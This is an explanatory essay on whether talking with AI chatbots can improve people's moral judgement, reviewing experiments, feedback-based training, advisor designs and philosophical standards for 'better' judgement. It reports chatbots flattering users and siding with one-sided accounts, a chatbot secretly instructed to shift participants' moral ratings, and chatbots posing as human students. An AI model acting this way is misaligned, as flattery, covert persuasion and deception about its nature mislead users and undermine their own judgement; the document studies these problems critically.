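# Can interaction with AI systems improve human moral judgement, and how would it be measured?

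## Moral judgement, chatbots and training from feedback

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, policy or character is right or wrong, together with the reasoning behind it. People have always formed these judgements partly by talking with friends, parents, clergy or colleagues. Many now also put moral questions to chatbots, AI programs that converse in ordinary language, and experiments show that the replies can change what people think is right. It is much less clear whether these changes are ever improvements, or how to measure that.

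*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) lists moral progress among the possible benefits of AI. It describes a proposal for a "Socratic" system that would supply evidence for different positions, clarify concepts, help with the logic of an argument and make people aware of their own limitations. These tasks all leave the moral judgement to the person, whereas people who bring moral questions to chatbots today mostly ask for a judgement.

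Suppose an employee learns that her manager has promoted a relative of his who performs poorly. She tells a chatbot the story and asks whether the manager was wrong.

### What the conversation can change

Her verdict may change from thinking the promotion was wrong to thinking it was acceptable, or the reverse. Her reasons may change while her verdict stays the same. She may have started with little more than annoyance and now have an argument that a manager who decides on a relative's career has a conflict of interest and owes the other candidates a fair process. Or she may have picked up a belief about the facts, possibly a false one, such as that nobody else applied. Her confidence may change, so that she becomes certain of something she only suspected, without any new reason. Her later conduct may also change, including whether she complains, how she treats the relative, and what she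 does years later when her own cousin applies for a job on her team.

A person's verdict, reasons, confidence and conduct can change independently, so a test that records only one of them can mislead. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter users more than the facts or good advice warrant. In that work, sycophantic chatbots made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes without their realising it, and people who had talked through a quarrel with one became less willing to apologise. People's conduct can also change while their values stay the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Some users had sent partners or relatives a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately, saying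 things like "it wasn't me".

The example of the manager and his relative comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated a set of wrongs, including this promotion, on two nine-point scales, one for how immoral the act was and one for how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their immorality rating, and four with a control chatbot that kept to non-moral talk. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's initial immorality rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. If the rating was exactly five, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

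The chatbot shifted ratings in both directions. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the control scenarios hardly moved. Ratings of deserved punishment moved less, and inconsistently, so a person can come to think the promotion worse without wanting the manager punished more. The sample is small, and the rule always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when measured again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

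Suppose one participant had rated the promotion at 8 and another at 3. The rule would have had the chatbot argue for leniency with one and severity with the other, over the same manager and the same relative. The direction would not have depended on anything about favouritism. Either participant may have ended up nearer the right answer, but only by luck, and a researcher who saw only the ratings before and after could not tell which had. This is the basic reason a change in verdict is not necessarily an improvement. It holds even for someone who is sure that nepotism is wrong, because a person can reach that conclusion through bad reasoning.

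The chatbot also has only the employee's side of the story, a problem that no rating scale detects. She may have left out, or never known, that two stronger candidates had turned the job down. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that one common form of sycophancy was agreeing outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. An automatic grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Agreement of this kind would make the employee more confident in her existing verdict without teaching her anything about the promotion.

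Sharma and colleagues go further, arguing that a system risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even with good intentions. Someone who cares mainly about getting the answer right could reply that people often take sound advice on trust and are better off for it. The dispute depends on what "better" means. Philosophers define it differently, but no plausible definition treats a change in someone's judgement as an improvement in itself.

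### How a chatbot comes to answer as it does

A chatbot is a language model used for conversation. A language model is an AI system that developers have trained to produce text. They first train it to predict how passages continue, using an enormous body of writing. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1, a large model, after only this first stage of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

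Further training makes such a model useful to the employee. Developers first teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. They then use feedback-based training to make it produce more of the replies that people, or models used in their place, rate highly.

For example, suppose the model produces two replies to her question. One tells her that she is right and that the promotion was a disgrace. The other tells her that favouring a relative is usually unfair to the other candidates, and asks what she knows about how the firm chose. A rater reads both and marks the one they prefer. Developers collect a great many comparisons like this, on all sorts of topics, and use them to train a second model, the preference model (Lambert calls it a reward model), to predict which of two replies people would choose. The preference model then replaces the raters, because people could not read and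 rank every reply that the training requires. The chatbot generates replies, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The formal version also limits how far the chatbot may drift from its starting point.

No step of this training requires anyone to establish whether promoting the relative was wrong. One rater may think hard about fairness before choosing a reply, while another may prefer the one that sounds warm or agrees with the person asking. In both cases the preference model receives only a mark beside one reply, and it learns whatever pattern best predicts the marks. If raters lean even slightly towards agreement, the preference model can learn to score agreement highly. The chatbot then learns to agree with users, and so can become sycophantic without anyone intending it.

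Companies have added other training methods since the early chatbots. Lambert describes feedback on preferences as one part of a longer process, which now includes training on tasks where a program can check the answer. That helps with mathematics but not with the manager's question about nepotism, which has no answer key. Someone still has to judge the replies to questions like hers, and increasingly the judge is another model working from written principles. To make Claude less sycophantic about relationships, Anthropic's researchers had it write two replies to each of a set of invented scenarios. A separate copy of Claude then graded the replies against the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The procedure is similar to training on human ratings, but the standard is the company's text instead of the rater's preferences. Sharma and colleagues note that human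 feedback still plays a central role.

### Influence in both directions

People's ratings shape the model, and the model's replies also shape the people who will do the next round of rating. Claude's replies carry thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and other developers collect similar signals. If the chatbot tells the employee that the promotion was a disgrace, she may well press thumbs-up. She may also come away with a harsher standard for managers and judge the chatbot's replies by it next month.

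There is evidence for each half of this loop. For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort their beliefs about reality or to take over their value judgements or value-laden actions. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. For the effects of the replies, Teng and colleagues found that participants still held their altered standards after two weeks. When Cheng and colleagues applied their methods to a long-running study of 1,015 people, they found that those who had talked to sycophantic or biased models went on to ask for ready-made judgements and decisions more than others did.

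None of these studies followed a group of users through altered standards, altered ratings and a retrained model, so it is an inference that these steps form a loop. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowering potential became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. A loop would produce that increase, but so would a change in who sends feedback, and they do not claim to know the cause. Still, if the chatbot has changed the employee's standards, her approval of the chatbot is not an independent check on whether they changed for the better.

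### How many people ask

Surveys seldom measure how often people ask chatbots for moral advice, so most of the available figures cover related uses. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. One in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, and about a quarter reported using them daily for any purpose. Among 121 participants in the experiment behind *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. These participants were heavy users in general, with 43% using chatbots several times a day, so the 45% figure is weak evidence about the wider public.

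Records of actual conversations don't rely on people's memory, but they are hard to classify. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance. Ethics was one of nine topics, and four others (health, careers, relationships and money) made up 76% of these requests. This doesn't show that moral questions are rare, because they mostly come up within questions about something else. The classifier picked out people asking what they should do, so "was my manager wrong?" might not have counted at all. If it did count, it could easily have gone under careers, because each conversation was assigned to its most prominent topic.

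Cheng and colleagues' classification fits the employee's case better. Its category for normative judgement includes the example "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" They contrast this with "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?", which leaves the judging to the user. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, users asked for the answer in more than 90% of the requests that concerned their beliefs, whether about people's motives or about right and wrong.

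Cheng and colleagues also collected chat histories donated by 52 regular users, about 140,000 messages going back as far as December 2022. Within individual users, the odds that a personal question was a request for a ready-made judgement, decision or text rose by roughly 40% a year. The donors had underestimated how often they made such requests, and many were unhappy to find out. If other people misjudge their habits in the same way, surveys will undercount these requests.

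Attitudes to taking advice from AI are mixed. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes a Wharton business school study in which most people would not prefer to take ethical advice from a computer, though attitudes shifted when they saw how good the advice could be. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a British poll in which more than half of adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice thought it more helpful than friends or family. The two findings are compatible because the poll's figure covers only people who had already chosen to ask AI. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users described thinking through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot, but several were uneasy about relying on it for spiritual or existential guidance.

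For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) asked 695 Americans, in two surveys during 2025, how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". People who were more religious sought advice more often, even though religious institutions have spoken warily about AI. The correlation with how religious people said they were was 0.21 in one survey and 0.27 in the other, and with how often they prayed and attended services it was 0.31 and 0.33. These correlations are modest, with religious practice accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people.

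Most of the link seems to come from a general habit of seeking moral advice, which religious participants did more often from all kinds of sources. When Zheng and colleagues took account of thirteen sources that were neither religious nor AI, this habit accounted for 81% of the link with religious practice in one survey and 66% in the other. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters accounted for a smaller part. This belief matters more for the employee's case, because a person who regards the chatbot as an authority has a motive for deference, which means adopting a view because the adviser holds it, without judging the adviser's reasons. Zheng and colleagues conclude that religious people may be receptive to AI advice because of their religiosity, but surveys that question each person once cannot establish that, as they acknowledge. They also do not claim that people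 who ask a chatbot for moral advice then follow it.

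## Choosing the kind of help: advice, questioning or group discussion

The employee who wants to know whether her manager was wrong to promote his relative could get several kinds of help. An AI system could work out an answer from values she has given it. It could question her until she has a better answer of her own, or take the manager's side and argue with her. It could also join a conversation between her and her colleagues. The choice depends partly on her aim. She may have to decide by Friday whether to complain, or she may want to judge such cases better for the rest of her career. Most of the proposed designs favour one of these aims and serve the other less well.

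### Advice from the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that takes a person's moral criteria, gathers the relevant facts and recommends whatever fits the criteria best. They start from the premise that people often fall short of their own standards for lack of time or information. A shopper who cares about animals may have no quick way to find out which eggs really are free-range, so she goes by the picture on the box. She needs help applying the values she already has. Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and has no stake in them, but their advisor uses each user's own moral standards.

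The advice therefore always has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". Suppose the employee says that fair competition for jobs matters most to her, followed by good relations within the team. The advisor would gather what information it could on how the firm advertised the post, who else applied and how their records compared with the relative's. It might then rank her options by how well they fit her values: first asking the HR department quietly, then making a complaint, then saying nothing.

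If she can't state her principles, the software could ask what she thinks about various cases and infer rules from her answers. She could also choose a ready-made version set up by, say, Catholic or utilitarian experts. A panel of moral experts would add filters to every version so that it never recommended, for example, killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that such filters would sometimes give the wrong result, as when killing an attacker is the only way to save others, but they think these cases are rare enough not to matter much.

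So far the advisor only helps the employee act on the values she already has. Giubilini and Savulescu also expect it to improve those values, by giving advice that she finds hard to accept. They imagine someone who wants to be altruistic as effectively as possible, and whose advisor tells her to give away half her income. She can decide that she owes more than she thought, give a third of her income instead, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. Philosophers call this process of adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit each other "reflective equilibrium". The employee might face a similar choice if she told the advisor that family ties should never affect hiring, and it then advised her not to recommend her cousin for a job.

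Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that people have a stable set of values to enter into an AI advisor. Moral judgements vary with how someone describes a case, whether the harm came from an act or a failure to act, and what the person judging has recently experienced. Watching the video of George Floyd's murder could change a person's views on racial justice in minutes without changing the settings in their advisor. A defender of the advisor could reply that it is meant to correct this instability. Liu and colleagues answer that the variation is often useful, because people need to weigh the same considerations differently in different situations.

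That answer is only partly convincing. Some variation does reflect real differences between cases, but if the employee condemns favouritism towards the manager's relative and excuses it towards her own cousin, a check on her consistency would be useful. The objection is a bigger problem for a stored profile, and would apply much less to an advisor that asked her afresh about each case.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the biases the advisor is supposed to correct would affect how people react to its advice. People tend to accept information that suits their outlook and attack information that doesn't. In one set of studies that Liu and colleagues cite, people's willingness to act on an AI's judgement depended on whether it matched their existing moral and political intuitions. The employee might follow the advisor when it condemned her manager and ignore it when it brought up her cousin,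 so the unwelcome advice that was supposed to improve her values would have no effect.

People don't always resist in this way. In the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot argued against each participant's initial leaning, and the ratings still moved on average. But those participants were judging strangers in invented scenarios and had nothing to lose by giving way.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a person can only tell good moral advice from bad if she already knows what good advice is, in which case she hardly needs the advisor. This goes too far, because it is often easier to recognise a good reason than to find one. The employee might never have thought of the manager's conflict of interest by herself, but still see its importance as soon as someone mentions it.

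Liu and colleagues see more promise in narrower uses, such as helping doctors with ethical dilemmas. Hospitals have large collections of patient records and trained ethicists who could help design the system. Doctors also already reason from agreed principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A firm with a written policy on conflicts of interest would have some of the same advantages. Still, the record in medicine is discouraging. Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their advisor on IBM's Watson, which recommended treatments. Liu and colleagues point out that some of Watson's cancer recommendations were unsafe, and that it ranked treatments only by disease-free survival, even if a patient also cared about other things.

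### Assistants that learn what the user values

A personalised assistant could learn the employee's values from her behaviour instead of relying on stated principles. Giubilini and Savulescu imagined an advisor that remembers a user's answers, and a chatbot with access to years of her conversations would have much more information. If she asked about the promotion, it would tell her roughly what she would have concluded anyway.

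This kind of prediction is useful when someone can't speak for herself. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal to estimate what unconscious patients would want by training a system on records of past medical decisions. But the employee can speak for herself, and learning that she would probably condemn the promotion gives her no reason to do so.

In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues report the philosopher Leuenberger's objection that a personalised advisor extrapolates cautiously from what users already believe, and so leaves them less room to develop. Leuenberger would prefer a general advisor that confronts users with competing views. Liu and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the assistant also learns from which advice users accept. It would offer more of the advice they like and less of the advice they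 reject, until it became a form of "self-reinforcing cheerleading". Feedback-based training can push a chatbot in the same direction.

Giubilini and Savulescu leave room for outside influence. Their advisor could propose values the user hadn't considered, or tell her what admired moral leaders did in similar situations, though somebody would have to choose those leaders. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, argue that every design of this type faces a dilemma. If a system only makes people more consistent with their existing values, it respects the differences between them but improves them very little. A system that steers them towards a particular moral view can improve them more, but anyone who doesn't share that view must either obey the machine or carry on as before.

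The dilemma is much more serious when the employee is still deciding what is right than when she is making a practical choice. An assistant does little harm, for example, by remembering that she is a vegetarian when it suggests a restaurant.

### Questions instead of answers

One way out of the dilemma is to help the person reason and leave the conclusion to her. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) develops an assistant of this kind, which he calls SocrAI and first devised with Jan Deckers. He objects that the artificial moral advisor leaves the user too little to do. She enters her values, receives a recommendation, and accepts or rejects it without having to understand how it follows from her values. If the advisor broke down, she would judge no better than before she used it, and possibly worse for lack of practice.

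With the Socratic assistant, the user answers first. The assistant then tests the facts, concepts, logic and ethical plausibility of her answer, and she defends or revises it. Suppose the employee says that the promotion was wrong because the relative didn't deserve it. The assistant might ask whether she has seen his results or only heard about them, and whether "deserve" refers to past work or potential. If she has also said that managers should be free to choose people they trust, it might ask how that fits with her complaint. To test plausibility, it would tell her what the main ethical theories imply about favouritism, without recommending any of them.

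Besides asking questions, the assistant could warn her that she was too tired to make an important decision, and suggest how to carry out a decision she had made. Lara also wants it to help her imagine how the manager sees the matter. She would try to understand his view but not necessarily sympathise with him, because telling her to sympathise would bring in a moral value from outside.

Lara expects that someone who practises in this way will come to judge better without the assistant. Testing this prediction would mean giving that person new cases with the assistant switched off. Lara concedes that so much questioning may confuse and discourage people, and that it will suit only those who think an examined life is worth the trouble. Few people seem to seek it out, since the users whose conversations Cheng and colleagues classified mostly just asked for the answer.

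Volkman and Gabriels think the Socratic assistant is an improvement, but they object to its neutrality. The real Socrates defended his own opinions, whereas Lara's assistant is more like a librarian. They doubt that bland questions about logic and evidence can teach anyone what is worth caring about. They also doubted, in 2023, that AI systems would soon have better moral judgement than a clever adolescent. Models have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't answer the objection to neutrality, because even a very capable assistant that kept its views to itself would withhold something a good teacher provides.

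Volkman and Gabriels propose instead a collection of AI mentors, each trained in a different moral tradition, who would debate with the user and with one another. A Stoic mentor might tell the employee to concentrate on what she can control, which does not include her manager's character. A Confucian mentor might take the manager's duties to his family more seriously than she does. She would remain in charge of the discussion and decide what to take from it. Volkman and Gabriels would judge her progress as a philosophy teacher judges a student's, by the clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity of her contributions.

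One objection is that mentors who disagree make moral questions harder. Volkman and Gabriels reply that this is intended, since people become skilled by struggling with hard questions. That is reasonable for someone with years to spend on her moral education, but not much help to an employee who has to decide within days.

Lara's case for neutrality also deserves more weight than they give it. If a designer's values heavily direct the discussion, the user's resulting values are hard to call her own. Having many mentors reduces this danger only if they really differ. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that language models have political and moral biases of their own, so the opposing views they present may seem diverse but come from a narrow range. If one model plays both the Stoic and the Confucian, the employee may hear the same outlook from both.

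### Arguing with an opponent

In May 2026, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues published CONSIDER, a tool that gives the user a single committed opponent. They designed it for disputes such as abortion, immigration and war, which people increasingly avoid because the social consequences of disagreeing have become so severe. One person uses it at a time, in private.

The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete. A chatbot then asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to correct. Next, a separate model uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees, including that person's core values and the commitments they would not give up. Another chatbot then argues with her as that person. Afterwards, further models analyse the transcript to list points of agreement and disagreement, assess how far the user acknowledged the limits of her knowledge,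 and identify the moral concerns that came up.

The profile comes before the argument because a chatbot that improvised its opposition might drift towards the user's wording and assumptions, or give in too easily. A fixed profile gives it a position to hold. The whole process uses written instructions to Llama 3 models, without special training, so a designer can now build structured moral questioning fairly cheaply.

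Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want CONSIDER to clarify what the user values and exactly where she and her opponent disagree, not to bring people closer together. They take this aim from John Stuart Mill, who argued that people who never meet serious opposition hold even their true beliefs as "dead dogma". Other researchers have used chatbots to move people towards the middle of a scale on divisive topics, and counted the movement as success. But a person who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to a confident opponent.

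Nobody has yet measured whether the tool works, either during a session or afterwards. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed its risks, and their worries suggest what an experiment should look for. Users might treat the exchange as a contest to win, or become more entrenched in their views. They might also adopt the chatbot's summary of their view in place of their own words, or come to prefer arguing with software to arguing with people.

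The employee's problem is much less divisive than abortion, but she could use the same method. An AI that kept defending the manager would at least make her consider that he may have had reasons, though it could not tell her what they were.

### Joining a discussion among people

Her colleagues might be able to, since one of them may know that two stronger candidates turned the job down, which no chatbot could work out from her account. This is a good reason to use AI within group discussions rather than in place of them. Some systems already rephrase heated messages or add perspectives that a group has missed. The best known, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that a whole group can endorse and that still reflect the minority's criticisms. Two recent experiments tested whether AI participants can also improve a group's reasoning.

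For *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues recruited 217 university students online and put them in groups of three to discuss whether a self-driving car should swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course and protect the passenger, or choose at random. In 31 groups, all three members were human. In the other 62, the third member was a chatbot posing as a student. The chatbot was supportive and sought consensus in 29 of these groups, and was sceptical and contrarian in 33. Each student chose an option and justified it alone, discussed it with the group by text for ten minutes, and then chose and justified again.

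Trained coders sorted the claims people made in the discussion. "The promotion was wrong" would be a simple claim. "It was wrong because nobody else had a fair chance" gives a reason, and "it was wrong unless nobody else applied" adds a condition. Each person's score was the share of their claims that had a reason, a condition or both. The average was 0.86 with the supportive AI and 0.77 with the contrarian AI, which is no real gain over the 0.76 in the all-human groups.

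The evidence for the supportive AI's advantage is fairly weak. If that AI made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred (p = .028). But the experiment compared two kinds of AI with the all-human groups, and a standard correction for two comparisons would double the p-value to .056, just above the usual limit of .05. The AI was also not the only difference between the groups, because the all-human groups had three people talking and the others had two.

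A larger problem is that the score measures how often people gave reasons or conditions, but not whether these were any good. "It was fine because he's family" counts as a claim with a reason, just like a careful argument about fair competition. Jin and colleagues also found that groups with either kind of AI moved less between moral themes, which they note could be a sign of better focus or of settling too early.

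The gain was not clearly present in the second justifications, which the students wrote only a few minutes later. Jin and colleagues scored these texts for complexity, meaning the variety of moral concerns in them and how far apart those concerns were, and neither kind of AI made a reliable difference. The discussion was scored differently, so the reasoning habit may have carried over without this measure detecting it. About a fifth of the students changed their choice, and neither the presence nor the type of AI reliably affected this. The study had no later follow-up.

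Also, only 24% of students with the contrarian AI and 29% of those with the supportive one identified it as an AI. A firm could hardly disguise a chatbot as a member of staff, and a supportive AI may have less influence once people know what it is.

In *Ethics Training Agents* (September 2026), Seo, Jang and colleagues told their participants about the AI from the start. Forty-five science and engineering undergraduates in South Korea met in 15 groups of three, each with three AI participants and an AI facilitator that managed turns and summarised ideas. One AI participant stressed care for people at the margins, another duties and principles, and the third practicality. For about an hour the groups discussed a contact lens that records what its wearer sees. They listed the people it would affect, wrote imaginary reviews from those people's point of view, identified problems and proposed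 solutions.

Before and after the session, the students rated their own ethical sensitivity by responding to statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Their ratings rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. These are very large effects, but they come from students' opinions of themselves, given just after an hour spent practising what the statements describe. Seo and colleagues didn't test whether the students could spot an ethical problem in a new design, and they didn't repeat the ratings later, so they can't say whether the rise lasted.

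The study also had no comparison group. Seo and colleagues explain that removing the AI participants would have halved the size of each group, and that replacing them with people would have raised other difficulties. These are real obstacles to isolating the effect of AI, but a university deciding whether to buy such a system would mainly want to know whether students learn more with it than from the same exercise without it. Some of the students' comments suggest that the exercise itself mattered a great deal. Students mostly credited their new awareness to listing the people affected and writing the reviews, and both steps come from Judgment Call, a workshop game for human teams that doesn't require AI.

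The students mainly complained that the AI participants were too agreeable, accepting almost any point whatever outlook they were supposed to represent. They rated the AI participants below their human peers for contribution, diversity and influence. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jin and colleagues, whose supportive AI did better than the contrarian one, because the two studies measured different things. A friendly partner may well encourage people to spell out their reasons but leave them feeling that nobody has challenged those reasons.

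Some students found the AI participants useful. They felt less pressure to fill silences, and they liked having minority views voiced without fear of the majority. But the students talked less to one another. They put 59 of their 74 questions, about 80%, to the AI participants, when an even spread would have been 60%. When an AI and a person in the group had voiced the same opinion, one student found it easier to question the AI, but got only about 80% of the answer they wanted. The employee could lose far more if she asked the AI about the promotion while the colleague who knew about the other two candidates waited to speak.

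## Deciding what counts as better moral judgement

Jin and colleagues counted how often students backed up their claims, and Seo and colleagues had students rate their own ethical sensitivity. Each measure assumes a view of what better moral judgement is. Anyone who claims that a chatbot improved the employee's judgement of her manager needs such a view too. But people disagree about what is right, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers.

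Realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so nepotism could be wrong even in a society where everybody approved of it. Anti-realists deny this, but most of them don't conclude that every moral judgement is as good as any other. Constructivists, for example, think that what a person ought to do depends on what follows from her own values. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) attacks the philosopher Sharon Street's version of this view, but describes it as allowing that a person can be mistaken about what is true for her. A constructivist can therefore say as readily as a realist that the employee's judgement has improved, but means that she has come closer to what her own values imply rather than to the realist's moral facts.

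No experiment with a chatbot will settle that dispute, but researchers can still ask how much each proposed standard assumes and what kind of person could meet it and still judge badly.

### Right answers and ideal judges

The most direct standard is agreement with the right answer. If promoting the relative was wrong, the employee's judgement improves when they come to think so. This standard is appealing because people ultimately want moral judgement to produce right decisions. A defendant, for example, cares more about getting a fair sentence than about how well the judge reasoned.

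Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, share that aim but object to measuring it directly. To score people's answers, a tester must first decide which answers are right, often on the same question those people are trying to work out. A critic can then ask why anyone should trust the tester's judgement, or that of whoever vouches for the tester. A test could avoid this by sticking to undisputed matters such as wanton aggression, but Schaefer and Savulescu point out that people probably have the most room to improve on controversial questions.

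Studies of philosophers cast some doubt on using experts' answers as the standard for better moral judgement. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, review studies by Eric Schwitzgebel and others in which ethics professors were no more likely than comparable people to vote, return library books or give to charity. Those studies measured conduct rather than judgement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a study in which philosophers' verdicts varied with the order and wording of the cases, and expertise did not reduce the effect.

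Respected authorities can also share the prejudices of their time. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn shares his society's belief that he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery, but he helps Jim escape. A tester who scored Huck by his agreement with local authorities would have marked him down. Using a language model's answers as the answer key could build a moral theory into the test without anyone noticing. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, cites evidence that recent ChatGPT models tend to give utilitarian answers, which judge acts by the total well-being they produce, and warns that developers and users may not realise this.

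A tester could use the ideal observer, the imaginary judge behind the artificial moral advisor, as the standard instead of a real judge. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act wrong is to say that such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with disapproval. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture and use all of them at once. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. By this standard, the employee's judgement would improve as she came to resemble the observer. This fits ordinary practice, since people in doubt ask someone well informed and impartial, and they distrust opinions that they formed in ignorance or out of self-interest.

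Giubilini and Savulescu discuss two common objections to Firth, that no human being could be such an observer and that the description neglects the role of emotion in morality. The employee could become more like the observer by losing the annoyance that made her notice a possible injustice.

Getting partway to full information can also lead a person astray. Suppose a chatbot helps her find out that the relative missed every sales target last year, and she condemns the promotion more strongly. If she also knew that two stronger candidates had turned the job down, she might not condemn it at all. Learning more can therefore move her verdict further from the ideal observer's. Firth required his observer to know everything partly because any shorter list of "relevant" facts would assume an answer about what matters morally. A tester has to use a shorter list, and should admit that choosing it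 involves a moral judgement.

### Consistency

Reflective equilibrium needs no outside judge. In the political philosopher John Rawls's version, a person starts from her considered judgements, meaning those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain, and adjusts them and her principles until they agree. In the narrow form, she only makes her initial opinions more consistent. In the wide form, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology, and she may abandon opinions she was sure of. Nobody could consider every principle and argument, so a person can only approach wide equilibrium.

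The best defence of reflective equilibrium is that there seems to be no alternative. A person offered a different standard can only decide whether to accept it by checking how it fits with everything else she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reflective equilibrium as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

But a bigot can pass a test of consistency. Schaefer and Savulescu imagine a "thoroughgoing racist" who holds that white people simply are morally superior. Suppose he thinks a manager may pass over black candidates in favour of a relative but must not do it to white ones, and he applies this rule without exception. He would score higher on consistency than someone who believes in equal treatment but occasionally fails to practise it.

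Defenders of wide equilibrium can reply that a bigot hasn't reached it until he has considered the relevant history and biology, and the arguments of the people he looks down on. Many racist views depend on false beliefs about facts, so this requirement would probably rule out a lot of real bigots. It wouldn't rule out all of them, because a person who starts with an extreme enough commitment may still hold it after considering every argument. Some defenders accept this and compare such a person to a scientist who follows scientific procedure but never gives up creationism.

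Consistency doesn't guarantee more right answers even for ordinary people. Suppose that favouritism is wrong, and that the employee condemns it in her manager but excuses it when her cousin benefits. She is right about one of the two cases. If she becomes consistent, she will be right about both if she condemns both, and about neither if she excuses both. When the two revisions are equally likely, she will on average be right about one case, as before. Schaefer and Savulescu argue that removing a contradiction is still a gain, since contradictory opinions cannot all be correct. That is true, but she gains only a chance of being right about both cases. Her expected accuracy rises only if something makes the correct revision more likely than the mistaken one.

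Rawls also accepted that one person might reach different equilibria, depending on where she starts and how her reflection proceeds. A chatbot that chooses which cases to raise first could influence which equilibrium she reaches. Different people may also reach different equilibria. Duettmann (2023), in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, cautions against hoping that everyone will converge on one set of values for AI systems to follow. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests going back to the point where two people's reasoning diverged and asking which of them made the better decision there. This is good advice for a tester with transcripts, although following it again requires the tester's own moral judgement.

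### Better procedure

Schaefer and Savulescu's own proposal is to look at how people reach their judgements. They start from an early paper in which Rawls described "competent judges" without mentioning what those judges conclude, and they arrive at six factors:

- logical competence, which includes seeing what follows from one's views and where they conflict
- conceptual understanding, such as being clear about what one means by "deserve"
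- empirical competence, which covers knowing and remembering relevant facts and weighing evidence
- openness to revising one's views
- empathetic understanding of what other people are going through
- avoidance of bias

Usefully, a tester can assess most of these six factors without deciding whether the promotion was wrong, so two people who reach opposite verdicts can both do well. Schaefer and Savulescu expect that improving the factors will usually make people more reliable, but they don't claim that the factors are necessary or sufficient for judging well.

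Bias is the hardest factor to define neutrally. Schaefer and Savulescu define it as considering something irrelevant to the judgement, so somebody has to decide what is relevant. A tester could let each participant decide, and count as bias only the influence of factors the participant thinks should not matter. This would detect much racial bias, because many people who treat others differently by race do not believe they should. But it would not count a committed racist as biased, because he thinks race does matter. Schaefer and Savulescu therefore prefer to declare some factors irrelevant from the start. They accept that this is a moral assumption, but a fairly modest one, since it leaves open what anyone should conclude about a particular case.

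Good procedure can also make a person's judgement worse if they start from bad premises. On one reading of the novel, Huck thinks that the reasons favour turning Jim in, and only sympathy stops him. If he had been more logical and set his friendship aside as a bias, he might have sent Jim back. Schaefer and Savulescu call this the "garbage in, garbage out" objection. They reply that other parts of the procedure would make Huck less likely to turn Jim in. He would learn that the racial theories behind slavery were false, appreciate what Jim would suffer, and become more willing to question a social morality that he already half doubted.

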